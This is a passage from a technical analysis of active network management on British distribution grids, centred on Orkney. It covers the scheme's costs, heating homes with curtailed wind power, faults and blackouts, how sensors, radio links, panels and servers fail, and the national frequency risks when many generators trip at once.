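SSEN probably has fuller figures. According to Kane and Ault, a consultancy that helped to develop the scheme has a contract to monitor each generator's curtailment and check the estimates that SSEN gave before connection. Publishing the results would help other developers judge how far to trust such estimates, and would show how much of the loss was due to a full network and how much to failed communication links, which caused a lot of needless curtailment in the early years.

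### £500,000 against £30 million

Kane and Ault put the cost of the Orkney ANM scheme at £500,000 and that of the alternative, another submarine cable, at an estimated £30 million. For 21.8 MW of generation, the scheme cost about £23,000 per megawatt. A new cable carrying 20 MW, like the existing ones, would have cost £1.5 million per megawatt.

The estimate for the cable looks realistic. SSEN spent £30 million replacing one of the two existing cables with a new 37 km one, which it connected on 5 November 2020 (SSEN 2020). Prices had risen since the original estimate, so a cable might have cost somewhat less in 2009.

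The comparison leaves out the energy the generators lose. At the Rousay turbine's rate of loss in 2016–17, the full 21.8 MW of generators would have lost about 17,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth £2.7 million. A £30 million cable that prevented this would have paid for itself in about eleven years, ignoring interest. The real loss must have been lower, since most of the other generators had better places in the queue or windier years to offset bad ones. A new cable also wouldn't have ended all curtailment.

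At an assumed interest rate of 5%, borrowing £30 million costs £1.5 million a year before any repayment. ANM was therefore cheaper for the islands as a whole if the generators' combined losses stayed below £1.5 million a year, or a little over half the Rousay rate. Losses probably did stay below that level, but ANM's true advantage was far smaller than sixty to one.

Smaller costs are missing too. Each generator had to provide its own communication link, and SSEN trained its control room staff and pays for monitoring. The three Strathclyde research contracts came to about £246,000, and Kane and Ault don't say whether the £500,000 includes them.

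One omitted point favours ANM. Kane and Ault note that a new cable would have left the constraints inside the islands, so SSEN would still have needed a way to manage them. For example, a turbine on Rousay could not use spare capacity under the Pentland Firth if the line out of Zone 1 were full.

The University of Strathclyde describes the £30 million as a postponed cost. Postponing it was valuable because the generators could start selling power years earlier, but developers would still need a larger connection to build much more than the scheme can hold.

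### Heating homes with curtailed power

Using more electricity nearby when the wind is strong can reduce curtailment. The Rousay trust tried this in the Heat Smart Orkney project, which ran from 2016 to 2018 and then continued on a smaller budget. The project cost £1.6 million, of which the Scottish Government paid £1.2 million. It installed 108 storage heaters and hot-water cylinders in 72 homes and took control of five existing devices. Together, all these devices could draw about 250 kW.

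A device at the turbine read the ANM system's instructions and sent them to a computer platform run by VCharge, an American company. When the ANM system reduced the turbine's output, the platform switched on heaters within a minute through the households' broadband connections. All the homes had to be in Zone 1 so that the extra demand would reduce the flow out of that zone.

For example, suppose the controller has limited the turbine to 400 kW, and heaters in Zone 1 then start to draw 200 kW. The flow at the constraint point falls by 200 kW. The ANM system measures the lower flow and can raise the turbine's setpoint to about 600 kW. It needs no information about the heaters, so SSEN didn't have to change its software or the generators' contracts.

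LIFO limited how often this could work. At any moment the controller is trimming one generator in the queue, and those behind it are shut down. If the Rousay turbine is shut down, switching on the heaters makes room for the generator being trimmed, further up the queue. The project could therefore help its own turbine only while the controller was trimming it, which was 2 to 4% of the time.

Compton and Hull report these results:

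| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the turbine would have lost while trimmed | 98 MWh | 39 MWh |
| Loss avoided by the heaters | 15 MWh | 3.3 MWh |
| Share of the loss avoided | 15% | 8% |
| Share of the loss that the system failed to detect | 18% | 49% |
| Energy drawn by the heaters | 20.5 MWh | 6.6 MWh |
| Share of that energy used during trimming | 74% | 50% |
| Extra income for the turbine | £2,300 | £510 |

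The project partners expected at most about two thirds of the loss to be avoidable, because the heaters could draw 250 kW and the average reduction to offset was 366 kW. The actual shares were much lower. Water tanks and storage heaters fill up, and residents don't always need the heat. The link to the turbine also failed in September 2019, when about half of that year's trimming losses occurred.

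Some heaters ran when the controller wasn't curtailing the turbine. The partners called this "zombie" load and at first suspected a fault. Much of it now seems to have come from residents pressing a boost button to heat their homes or water. The platform couldn't distinguish this use from its own errors, so its measured efficiency is hard to interpret.

Only one of the 72 households dropped out of the scheme, and 93% of survey respondents thought taking part was worthwhile. About a quarter reported lower fuel bills. The turbine earned about 15p for each extra kilowatt-hour, of which an average of 5p went to the household that had used the power.

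The income was tiny compared with the cost of the project, although a pilot has to pay for development that a later scheme could reuse. Compton and Hull expect a larger version to break even with about five turbines and 800 heating devices. Adding turbines should help a great deal because the heaters could earn money more of the time. In 2018, the Rousay turbine was partly curtailed for about 4% of the time and shut down for about 14%. During the shutdowns, the heaters could have earned money for a turbine ahead of it if that turbine's owner had been part of the scheme. This would have raised the time when the heaters could earn money from about 4% to 18%, with no extra heaters.

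### Faults in 2018 and 2021

The ANM scheme normally stopped its generators when there was a fault on the network. Flexible connections usually work this way, because a fault changes which lines carry the power and the DNO needs to be sure that no remaining line is overloaded. This is safe, but it can waste a lot of energy if the repair takes days and the damaged network still has some spare capacity.

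During a fault on the Orkney network in 2018, SSEN used the ANM system to hold generators' exports to a lower level, and all 23 ANM customers continued to export. SSEN described this as the first use of the method in Britain. Stewart Reid, its head of innovation, said the company would look at doing the same in its other ANM schemes.

A hypothetical example shows how much energy the method can save. Suppose one mainland cable is out of service, local demand is 20 MW and the generators outside the scheme are producing 30 MW. The remaining cable can carry 20 MW, so the network can take 40 MW of generation in total. Shutting down every ANM generator would leave 10 MW of this capacity unused. Over a three-day repair in steady wind, the ANM generators would lose 720 MWh that the network could have taken.

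SSEN's announcement doesn't give the cause of the fault, how long it lasted or how many megawatts the generators exported. It shows that the controller could run the scheme on a damaged network, but not how much energy this saved or how much the control room staff had to do. SSEN describes the event as something it chose to try, which suggests that people decided to keep the generators on and the software then enforced the lower limits.

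Three years later, a cable linking the islands to the mainland failed. It was the £30 million replacement, which had been in service for less than five months. SSEN restricted exports from the ANM generators while its engineers built 1.5 km of overhead line on the island of Hoy to bring the old, decommissioned cable back into use. According to SSEN's *Pentland Firth East update* (2021), they started on 23 March and energised the old cable on the evening of 30 March. SSEN then lifted the restrictions.

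Losing one cable halves Orkney's export capacity, and curtailment estimates that assume an intact network don't include this risk. Generators in the ANM scheme bear most of the lost capacity, since those with firm connections may keep running. After one cable failure, the restrictions could have lasted much longer if a spare cable had not been lying on the seabed.

### The blackout of November 2025

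At about 7 pm on 19 November 2025, every household in Orkney with mains electricity lost power. Some mobile phone networks also failed, according to Orkney Islands Council's *Praise for SSEN engineers as OLECG meets to assess power cut impacts* (2025). Parts of Caithness lost power too. Engineers restored supplies in stages, with some shorter interruptions, and reconnected the last homes just before midnight. They started Kirkwall Power Station to support the islands and returned it to standby by midnight, according to STV News' *Power cuts caused by network fault amid 'wild' Russia speculation*. The council rejected speculation that a Russian ship seen off northern Scotland was connected to the power cut.

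SSEN traced the blackout to a fault at a wind farm in Caithness, fairly close to a substation whose protection systems "did not operate as expected". As a result, the outage spread much more widely, SSEN explained in The Orcadian's *Caithness windfarm fault behind Orkney blackout, confirm SSEN*.

Protection normally isolates a fault by opening the nearest circuit breakers. If those breakers stay closed or open too late, relays further away detect the fault current and open other breakers, which disconnects many more customers. SSEN didn't say what went wrong at the substation, but a failure of this kind would fit its description. Orkney's second cable doesn't help in such a case, because both cables depend on the same part of the mainland grid.

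SSEN's explanation does not involve the ANM scheme. The "automated technology" it mentioned was the relays and breakers that isolate faults. These work separately from the ANM software, which is too slow to clear a fault. The faulty wind farm was on the mainland, outside the Orkney scheme. SSEN was still investigating when it gave this account, but it had already taken steps to correct the problem and reported no continuing concern about the network.

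The blackout therefore doesn't count against ANM's record, but it does show ANM's limits. Curtailment makes better use of the islands' existing cables when they are working, but it adds no new route for power when the mainland supply fails.

### The 220 MW link

SSEN Transmission, the sister company that owns the high-voltage grid in northern Scotland, is now building a 220 kV connection between Orkney and Caithness. It will allow up to 220 MW of new renewable generation to connect, about ten times what the ANM scheme added. SSEN Transmission's *Contracts awarded as Orkney-Caithness Link project gathers pace* puts the investment at more than £900 million. The link will run from a new substation at Finstown to another at Dounreay, through 14 km of underground cable and 53 km of submarine cable.

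The project has taken even longer than the ANM scheme. Public consultation started in 2017, and in December 2022 Ofgem said it was minded to approve the link. Construction at Finstown was under way by November 2024, when SSEN Transmission's *Step forward in Orkney-Caithness 220kV Subsea Link* (2024) gave 2028 as the expected date of full operation.

By 14 July 2026, contractors had finished drilling the ducts that will bring the cable ashore at both ends, but the submarine cable itself had not yet been installed (SSEN Transmission, *Major milestone reached on Orkney Link as drilling works completed at Dounreay*, 2026).

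Generators on the 33 kV network also need a connection to the new link. SSEN's distribution business plans a grid supply point at Finstown, where transformers will raise the voltage from 33 to 220 kV. SSEN's *Orkney Network Upgrades* describes it as the future main connection between the islands' distribution network and the transmission system. The supply point is part of a £55 million programme that also includes new substations, cables and stronger overhead lines. Flett (2026) reports in *£55m electricity upgrade to boost network resilience and reliability* that construction should start in spring 2027 and finish around the end of the decade. The link could therefore be operating for a year or two before all the local work is complete.

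The new connection should greatly ease the limit set by the two old cables. It won't end curtailment everywhere, because SSEN expects some constraints within the distribution network to remain and warns that new generators may have to wait for local reinforcement. The benefit to the Rousay turbine depends on how much of its lost output is due to the mainland cables rather than the lines out of Zone 1, but Compton and Hull's figures combine the two causes.

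## What happens when a sensor, link or controller fails

A flexible generator can lose output even when the line has plenty of room. If the controller can't measure the flow or reach the generator, it can't determine how much output is safe. British schemes then move the generator to its failsafe, a preset output that is often zero. According to *Flexible & Curtailable Connections* (Guinard, 2026), SSEN does this when measuring equipment, a communication link or the ANM system itself fails, because the system needs live measurements at all times to act before a line exceeds its limit.

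### The panel at the generator's site

If the link to a generator fails, the control centre can't order the generator to its failsafe, so a device at the site has to act alone. NGED uses the same control panel that passes on setpoints. The panel monitors its connection to PowerOn, the software NGED's engineers use to run the network. According to National Grid, when the connection drops, the panel enters a preset state and waits for a time that NGED chooses for each site. It then goes to Stage 1, as it would if the generator had ignored its setpoint. The output allowed at Stage 1 is zero by default. If the customer still doesn't respond, the panel goes to Stage 2, the trip.

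The panel cancels Stage 1 automatically once the connection returns, but only the control centre or someone at the site can cancel Stage 2. A wind farm that responds to Stage 1 in time may therefore be exporting again minutes after a brief radio failure, while one that responds a few seconds too late stays disconnected until somebody resets it.

Hood defines two modes for such failures. Hold mode prevents a generator from raising its output above the present level. Fail-safe mode applies preset setpoints that NGED has judged safe for the network. Either can start automatically after an equipment or link failure. Each panel can be in a different mode, so a fault at one site needn't affect the others.

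Hold mode is stricter than keeping the last setpoint. Suppose a 10 MW wind farm is producing 3 MW in a light wind with a setpoint of 10 MW when the link fails. If the wind then picks up, hold mode keeps the farm's output at 3 MW, whereas keeping the old setpoint would let it climb by 7 MW.

Even so, hold mode only slows the rise in flow. In the invented district from the first section, with 35 MW of wind, the flow can rise by up to 2.5 MW a minute. Holding the one flexible wind farm (10 MW) removes 0.5 MW a minute of that. The other 2 MW a minute comes from firm generators and falling demand, which nobody controls. If the flow is 6 MW below the limit when the link fails, the DNO has about three minutes in the worst case before the flow reaches the limit.

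When the link to the control centre fails, on most days there would be hours before the generator had to reduce its output. But the local panel can't detect this, because it measures only its own generator and not the load on the distant line. The control centre has that measurement but can't send it to the panel, so the panel has to act as if the line has no spare capacity.

### Seven failures

The table shows how the British schemes deal with each kind of failure, mostly under NGED's rules.

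| Failure | How it comes to light | What follows | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor | The reading disappears | An estimate from other meters, or failsafe | Generators behind that constraint |
| Sensor reading low | Comparison with other meters, if there are any | Nothing until somebody finds it | The network |
| Lost link to a site | The panel detects it | A wait, then Stage 1 | That generator |
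| Generator ignores an order | The panel compares output with setpoint | Stage 1, then Stage 2 | That generator, and perhaps the next in the queue |
| Failed calculation | The software finds no setpoints | Worst-case settings and an alarm, then fail-safe mode | All the generators affected |
| Crashed server | An alarm in the control room | The second server takes over | Nobody, if the changeover works |
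| Wrong setting or software bug | Tests, or repeated needless curtailment | Depends on the error | Usually the generator, sometimes the network |

#### Sensors that are wrong but plausible

A sensor that reads slightly low is more dangerous than a dead one, which is relatively easy to deal with because its reading vanishes. The 20 MW line in the earlier example of operating margins had a trim threshold of 18.25 MW and a trip threshold of 19.7 MW. If its meter reads 5% low, the controller trims at a true flow of 19.2 MW and trips at 20.7 MW. The flow can rise by another 1.75 MW before a trim takes effect, so it could reach nearly 21 MW. No alarm sounds, because a reading of 18 MW looks normal. If the meter reads 5% high instead, the controller trims at 17.4 MW, and the generators lose energy whenever the line is nearly full.

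State estimation can expose such errors by comparing meters with one another. Hood lets the designer decide whether a scheme is complex enough to need it. A simple scheme with one meter on one line may have no other reading to compare. Backup overload protection, which Hood accepts as a safeguard, would still detect an overload hidden by the low reading if it had its own instrument.

#### Generators that don't comply

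On Orkney, generators sometimes produced more than the controller allowed. Smarter Grid Solutions identified this as one cause of curtailment in a 2011 review, according to *Active Network Management (Orkney)*, a presentation by MacLeman, SSE's manager of distribution research.

A generator can exceed its limit by accident. NGED requires each site to measure its output with its own instruments, not those in the panel, and the two readings can differ. If the setpoint is 5 MW and a wind farm's meter reads 3% low, the farm's controller settles at about 5.15 MW while its meter shows 5 MW. NGED allows an excess of between 100 and 1,000 kW so that noise in the signal doesn't cause needless curtailment. If this site's allowance is 100 kW, the 150 kW excess causes the panel to signal the farm to cut its output to zero.

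If NGED's central software checks the power flow before the panel has forced the first generator to reduce its output, it may also curtail the next generator in the queue, even though that generator's owner was not at fault.

#### Calculations that fail

NGED's software may fail to find setpoints because the load flow doesn't converge, or because someone has switched the network into an arrangement its designers didn't foresee. Under Hood's standard, the software then calculates curtailment from the highest sensitivity factors and the lowest limits, and sends a high-priority alarm to the control room. After a delay, it goes into fail-safe mode.

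An example from National Grid Electricity Distribution (NGED), with three parallel 12 MVA circuits, shows roughly how much export capacity is lost at the first step. With all three in service, NGED allows 24 MVA in total. With one out of service, it can limit the other two to 6 MVA each, so that either could carry the full 12 MVA if the other failed. If the software can no longer tell how many circuits are working, it has to assume that one is out. The export limit then falls from 24 to 12 MVA even if all three circuits are fine, but generators can keep exporting up to that limit while an engineer investigates the alarm.

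Hood wants the delay before fail-safe mode to allow for the time that switching operations take. This makes sense because the software may not recognise the network halfway through a switching sequence but may recognise it again a few minutes later. The designer must also consider how a large, sudden loss of generation would affect the national system.

Keeping the old setpoints, as King's simulated controller did, would spare the generators this loss, but those setpoints may have been calculated before a circuit went out of service.

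#### Servers that crash

NGED runs its ANM software on duplicate servers, so one can take over if the other fails. The panels monitor their connection to PowerOn but not the ANM software's calculation. If both servers stopped while the connections stayed up, the last setpoints could remain in force, and the alarm would have to come from the central system.

Hood requires the control room to receive ANM alarms as high priority. The standard also requires at least one of these safeguards: delayed or gradual failsafe curtailment, backup overload protection, or a complete duplicate of the scheme.

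#### Settings that are wrong

The current that carries NGED's setpoints has a scale that covers both import and export: 4 milliamps (mA) stands for full export, 12 mA for zero and 20 mA for full import. Full scale is 5, 20 or 100 MW, depending on the size of the site. With export counted as negative, the customer's controller must convert a current *I* into a setpoint by the formula

setpoint = (*I* − 4) ÷ 16 × 2*F* − *F*

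where *F* is full scale. A 4 MW wind farm belongs on the 5 MW scale, where an export limit of 3 MW is 7.2 mA. If an installer has set the farm's controller to the 20 MW scale, it converts 7.2 mA into an export limit of 12 MW, which the farm can't exceed, so its output doesn't change. Thirty seconds later the panel escalates to Stage 1. The same thing happens at every curtailment, and in NGED's records the farm appears to be ignoring its orders. National Grid warns that a site which misreads the signal will suffer regular needless Stage 1 orders.

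The scale starts at 4 mA so that a broken wire, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for a valid setpoint. National Grid expects a site that receives 0 mA to cut its output to zero until the fault is fixed. The customer has to program this as an exception, because a controller that applied the formula on the 5 MW scale would convert 0 mA into permission to export 7.5 MW.

Wrong settings can also make a site's output cycle. A site that reduces output too slowly to meet its setpoint goes to Stage 1 and drops to zero. The panel then cancels Stage 1 and restores the setpoint, the output climbs again, and the next reduction is also too slow. National Grid calls this hunting. It resembles the oscillation described earlier, but it arises between the panel and the site, so wider thresholds at the central controller wouldn't stop it.

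Before a site connects, NGED sends it several setpoints, including zero, and triggers both stages from the site and from the control centre. These tests should catch a scaling error, but are less likely to reveal an error in the central software's data for a network arrangement that occurs once every few years. Hood asks staff to record the settings and the panel's software version, and to review the design after any significant change.

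### Orkney's radio links

The early Orkney scheme is the clearest case of generators losing output because of unreliable communications. Kane and Ault summarise a March 2012 review by the consultancy KEMA. Each generator was responsible for its own link to the ANM system. Some owners installed VHF radio, which was fairly reliable, but others used existing lower-frequency radio links, which caused problems. Whenever a link failed, the scheme tripped the generator to protect the network, so some generators had a great deal of unnecessary curtailment.

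MacLeman confirms in a presentation that both reviews of the scheme, by Smarter Grid Solutions in 2011 and KEMA a year later, discussed communications. MacLeman also compares the actual output of three unnamed ANM generators with SSE's estimates, giving each figure as a share of what the generator would produce at full output all year.

| Generator | Actual, after curtailment | Estimate for a windy year | Estimate for a calm year |
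|---|---|---|---|
| x | 35.5% | 42.1% | 35.2% |
| y | 44.1% | 36.6% | 35.5% |
| z | 41.2% | 43.8% | 38.9% |

Generator x did little better than its estimate for a calm year, which might be due to a faulty link. But generator y beat its estimate for a windy year by 7.5 percentage points, so the estimates were quite inaccurate. The table doesn't separate losses caused by radio faults from those caused by a full network or the wind.

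A 900 kW turbine that averages 40% of its capacity produces about 60 megawatt-hours a week. Compton and Hull valued the Rousay turbine's lost output at about £157 per megawatt-hour, so each week without a link would cost the owner roughly £9,500. An owner who knew this in advance would have had good reason to pay for a better radio. But the first owners to join had little operating experience to go on, and the DNO, which knew how the scheme would respond to a lost link, didn't bear the loss.

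Kane and Ault suggest that DNOs could set a minimum standard for communications, and NGED has since done so. Its ANM sites must use microwave, optical fibre or licensed UHF radio, depending on the capacity of the connection. Hood also requires NGED's own communication paths to be available at least 99.9% of the time.

### Ten seconds lost, twenty minutes to recover

In a case at UK Power Networks from 2016 or earlier, faulty software wrongly closed connections and sent generators short, frequent failsafe orders. To a wind farm's owner, this looks the same as a radio link that keeps cutting out, and for a long time people blamed the radio link.

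New radios can't fix a fault that lies elsewhere, so it's important to check whether the radio link is the cause. If the radio's log shows a good signal at the time of a failsafe order, something else caused the order. Radio also isn't the common cause if sites on optical fibre have the same trouble as those on radio.

UK Power Networks had warned, in slides published with MacLeman's, that communication faults could lead to failsafe curtailment. It proposed backup links and a clear division of responsibility, but a backup radio wouldn't have helped if the software was closing connections on both links.

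Short interruptions can do far more harm than their total length suggests. A link that is available 99.98% of the time is down for about 1.75 hours a year (0.02% of 8,760 hours). The effect on a generator depends on how many separate interruptions make up that time. The table assumes that every interruption triggers the failsafe, the generator then takes 20 minutes to recover, and no two recoveries overlap.

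| Length of each interruption | Number a year | Hours affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 hours | 1 | about 2 |
| 1 minute | 105 | about 37 |
| 10 seconds | 631 | about 210 |

In the last row, the link fails fewer than twice a day on average, for ten seconds each time, but the generator is restricted for 2.4% of the year, 120 times as long as the link is down. A recovery time of twenty minutes is plausible because Currie's controller may review a setpoint only every five minutes after a trip.

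The DNO could reduce the 210 hours by fixing the link, shortening the recovery, or having the panel wait before it acts. With a one-minute wait, none of the ten-second interruptions would trigger the failsafe.

Waiting can lose more energy than it saves if the DNO widens the operating margin to cover that minute. In the invented district, the flow could rise by 2 MW in a minute with the flexible wind farm in hold mode. Lowering the trim threshold by 2 MW all year would raise the wind farm's losses from 19% of its energy to about 27%, an increase much larger than the 2.4% that waiting was meant to save. Waiting is worthwhile only if the DNO keeps the margin unchanged and accepts some extra risk during that minute.

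### Backup links and servers

A setpoint depends on a chain of equipment. Measurements travel from a substation through PowerOn to the ANM servers, and the setpoint returns through PowerOn to the panel. If three links in a chain are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain is available 99.7% of the time, so it is down for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for a single link.

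Duplicating a link improves availability most when the two paths fail independently. Two independent paths, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. Real paths are rarely fully independent. Two radios may share a mast or a battery, and two fibres may run through the same duct. Duplicate servers protect against a failed power supply or disk, but if both run the same program on the same data, a bug can stop both.

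Hood's three safeguards also benefit different parties. Failsafe curtailment protects the network against failures that the scheme can detect. Backup overload protection also covers some that it can't, such as a sensor that reads low. Only a complete duplicate keeps the generators running when the first scheme breaks down. The standard requires just one of the three, so a DNO can comply with failsafe curtailment alone, which probably costs the DNO the least but its customers the most.

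### Safe for the network, at the generator's expense

The new wind farm in the invented district has a failsafe output of zero, even though its line is less than full on most days. The wind farm failed the worst-case test and could connect only because a controller would turn it down. Without the controller, zero is the only output that is safe in every possible hour.

If the wind farm kept running after losing its link, it could cause an overload only while a circuit was also out, because the district never exports more than 30 MW and can export 40 MW with both circuits in service. Suppose a circuit is out for 48 hours a year, the link is down for 8.8 hours, and exports would exceed 20 MW, the limit with one circuit out, for 9% of the time. If these are independent, all three coincide for about 16 seconds a year. Shutting down whenever the link fails avoids those 16 seconds but keeps the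 wind farm off for 8.8 hours a year, plus the time it takes to recover from each interruption.

The comparison is closer than it looks. The three events aren't independent, because a gale can bring down a line and a radio mast on the same night that every turbine is at full output. An overload may also permanently damage a cable or make a conductor sag too close to the ground, whereas a shutdown costs only money. And a DNO would find it hard to defend leaving a generator running when nobody could reduce its output.

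Still, the figures are a reason to treat a lost link differently when every circuit is in service than when the network is damaged. NGED's rules already limit how far a line can be overloaded with the ANM system off and all circuits working, and they allow the failsafe to be delayed or gradual. The generator would lose much less output with a long hold followed by a slow reduction than with a drop to zero after a few seconds, but a circuit could trip in the meantime.

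How hard anybody looks for such improvements depends partly on who pays for the lost energy. If the generator has a flexible connection, the DNO loses only staff time and goodwill from a needless shutdown. If it has a curtailable connection, the shutdown may bring the DNO closer to having to pay.

National Grid counts the time during which a generator's active setpoint is below its maximum setpoint towards the curtailment limit. It excludes maintenance of the network and of the communication system, even though this can mean full curtailment for an extended period. It is less clear whether failsafe cuts count, because the panel orders them through the Stage 1 contact, which is separate from the setpoint signal. It would help a developer to clarify this before signing.

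### Who answers for each link?

Most schemes divide responsibility at the generator's substation. NGED provides the path to its panel and a separate interface panel, and the customer is responsible for everything beyond that, including its own communications. Hood recommends that customers use equipment of the quality used for protection and design it to curtail the generator automatically if the equipment fails. SSEN divides responsibility similarly. According to Guinard, the customer must install the link from its own control system to SSEN's equipment in the substation.

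SSEN's live status page for Orkney uses one column, "Generator Site Issues", for three different problems: a failed link to a generator, a loss of power at the generator, and a software failure in the ANM panel. SSEN accepts responsibility for the panel software but not for the link, so when the column turns red, the owner can't tell from the page whether to call SSEN or a radio engineer.

Responsibility is even less clear on the Isle of Wight. According to SSEN's page for that scheme, SSEN is responsible for the link to the generator, but the generator must resolve any problem with it. The page has almost the same layout as the Orkney one, so somebody most likely left out the word "not" when adapting the text. A generator shut down by a faulty link earns nothing while the two sides settle who should repair it.

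### What DNOs publish

NGED's 99.9% figure is a design requirement for its communication paths and doesn't measure their actual performance. SSEN's status pages show current faults but not how often a zone has failed. UK Power Networks' record of lost access at each site is more informative because it identifies curtailment caused by failed communications, but it counts a failsafe order on a calm day, when a wind farm has little output to lose, the same as one in a gale.

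The owner of a single site may struggle to find out why their generator was curtailed. NGED's control centre can sometimes indicate the reason, but the company doesn't offer to explain every event.

Even if every DNO published availability, a developer couldn't use it alone to work out how long generators were restricted, since the same 99.98% can mean 2 hours of restriction or 210. The developer also needs to know how many interruptions there were and how long generators took to return to normal output. DNOs already report this kind of detail for households, with separate figures for the number of customers who lose supply and the minutes they spend without it.

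## When one fault or attack reaches many generators at once

When a wind farm loses its communication link and drops to its failsafe output, it protects the local line, and the lost output is too small to matter nationally. If several hundred wind farms do the same within a few seconds, every local line is still safe, but the country loses as much generation as if a large power station had failed.

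Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles of alternating current a second. The rotors of large power stations turn in step with this frequency. When generation suddenly falls short of demand, the rotors give up some of their energy to fill the gap, so they slow down and the frequency falls. MacIver, Bell and Nedd (2021), in *An Analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB Transmission System Frequency Incident*, use this formula for the initial rate:

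rate of fall (Hz per second) = lost power × 50 ÷ (2 × inertia)

Inertia is the energy stored in the rotating machines, measured in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s). With 200 GVA·s of inertia, a sudden loss of 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.125 Hz per second.

To stop the fall, the national system operator pays batteries and power stations to raise their output automatically, a service called frequency response. If there isn't enough response and the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, relays on the distribution networks begin to disconnect customers.

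### The power cut of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV transmission line. Circuit breakers cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. But within about a second of the strike, the grid had lost some 1,561 MW of generation. MacIver and colleagues reconstructed the sequence with a model that closely matched the recorded frequency:

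| What disconnected or stopped generating | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators with vector shift protection | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Small generators with rate-of-change protection | 430 MW | 1,561 MW |

The small generators disconnected because of the settings of their loss-of-mains protection, not because of ANM. This protection shuts down a generator when its part of the network seems to have separated from the national grid, because the generator might otherwise keep local wires live on its own. Vector shift relays were set to trip if the phase angle of the local voltage jumped by more than 6 degrees, and rate-of-change relays if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. The generators were still connected to the grid, but the lightning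 fault set off the vector shift relays, and the resulting loss of generation set off the rate-of-change relays.

The loss of the first 150 MW may have pushed the rate of fall in frequency past the relays' threshold. Inertia was about 220 GVA·s, so a loss of 1,131 MW gives a fall of 0.129 Hz per second, just above the threshold. Without the 150 MW, the rate would have been 0.111 Hz per second, just below it. The formula treats Britain as a single point and the losses as instantaneous, so it isn't accurate enough to confirm this with margins this narrow. But it shows how the loss of one group of small generators can help to trip another hundreds of miles away.

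The ESO, as the national system operator was then known, was holding enough response to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, but some of it was not delivered. The trade magazine Network (2020) puts the shortfall at up to 17% in certain categories. More generation tripped over about the next minute, the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and the relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. According to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), the system recovered within 45 minutes, but the event disrupted more than 500 rail services. In simulations by MacIver and colleagues, either fuller delivery of the response or up-to-date relay settings could have prevented the disconnections.

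Nobody knows exactly how much small-scale generation tripped. The ESO estimated the rate-of-change losses at 350 MW, but the reconstruction reproduced the fall in frequency only when these losses were at least 430 MW. Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?* attributes this uncertainty to the DNOs' lack of detailed monitoring. An ANM scheme would at least have measured the output of its own generators.

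The industry was already replacing the old settings with a threshold of 1 Hz per second, or 0.5 for thermal plant, and planned to finish in 2022. With ANM, the equivalent danger would be hundreds of control panels connected to the same control centre with the same timer setting. If the centre's link failed, all their timers would start at the same moment.

### How much may one failure switch off?

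The main British security standard defines a "normal infeed loss risk", a loss of generation that the national system must withstand without an unacceptable fall in frequency. *Relating to 132 Network Design* (Hood, 2024) gives the current figure as 1,320 MW. The Orkney scheme, at 21.8 MW, is about a sixtieth of that size, so its complete failure would hardly affect the frequency.

Current totals for the largest British schemes are hard to find, and the capacity of a single scheme could understate how much generation one failure would affect. Several schemes may depend on the same servers or radio masts, so the DNO has to add up the capacity of all the generators that rely on them. But the system loses only what those generators are producing at the time. Losing 1,320 MW would take 132 wind farms of 10 MW each at full output, or 330 at an average of 40% of full output.

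NGED's general policy of June 2023, POL: SD11 by Hood, sets the company-wide limit of 300 MW. The limit covers changes in generation and storage as well as demand. It applies after the loss of a circuit and after failures of computers and telecommunications, including a fault in one component while another is out for maintenance. NGED therefore typically installs three independent copies of each IT component, so that one can keep working when the other two are unavailable.

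The policy's section on failure mitigation requires only that any failure the scheme can detect must raise the high-priority alarm described earlier. An alarm helps staff respond but doesn't keep generators from shutting down together, so the national system relies on the 300 MW limit and the spare equipment for protection.

Hood's 2024 policy, which covers NGED's 132 kV networks, raises the limit from 300 to 1,320 MW. When computers or telecommunications fail, the net change must also not exceed 300 MW per minute without the system operator's agreement. The policy adds ANM servers and the clocks that synchronise equipment by GPS to the list of components whose failure the design must survive. A wrong time signal could disrupt many sites at once.

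It isn't clear which limit now applies to an ANM scheme. Under the 2024 policy, designers of actively managed networks are to follow SD11, and the 2023 issue of SD11 has the lower limit. Unless NGED has since revised SD11, the lower limit presumably still applies.

A loss of 1,320 MW isn't always safe, because the system operator doesn't always hold that much response. It normally plans for the largest single loss possible at the time, which on 9 August 2019 was only 969 MW. The limit per minute matters more when the operator holds less response. At 300 MW per minute, a loss of 1,320 MW takes almost four and a half minutes, which gives slower power stations time to raise their output.

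Sudden losses of generation also make frequency fall faster when inertia is lower. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved a staged cut in minimum inertia from 120 to 102 GVA·s, to save up to £96 million a year. At 102 GVA·s, an instant loss of 1,320 MW would make frequency fall by 0.32 Hz per second. Without any response, frequency would drop below 49.2 Hz, the limit the operator aims to stay above, in about two and a half seconds.

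To compensate, the operator, now called NESO, will buy another 200 MW of fast response. The decision is inconsistent about how much this helps. According to one passage, it reduces the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23 years, but according to another, it only stops the lower inertia from raising the risk. Ofgem had rejected the plan in December 2025, after a review by Keith Bell, one of the researchers who reconstructed the 2019 event, found that NESO hadn't presented its evidence clearly enough. Ofgem approved the plan after NESO supplied more evidence.

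The policy covers the loss of any single unit in the national balancing market, but not every combination of losses. NESO estimates that covering every combination would double its spending on this type of response. Most small generators aren't in that market, so a failure that shut down hundreds of them wouldn't count as the loss of a single unit, even though the same response would help. If a power station tripped at the same time, the response might not be enough for both.

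NGED's limits also apply only to NGED. If two DNOs bought the same control software and a bug stopped both systems, each DNO's loss could stay within 1,320 MW while the combined loss exceeded it.

### Staggering, holding and dividing

Suppose one control centre manages sixty 10 MW wind farms, all at full output, and loses its link to every one. If each panel waits 60 seconds and then orders its farm to cut output to zero within 30 seconds, the country loses 600 MW in half a minute, which breaks the limit of 300 MW per minute.

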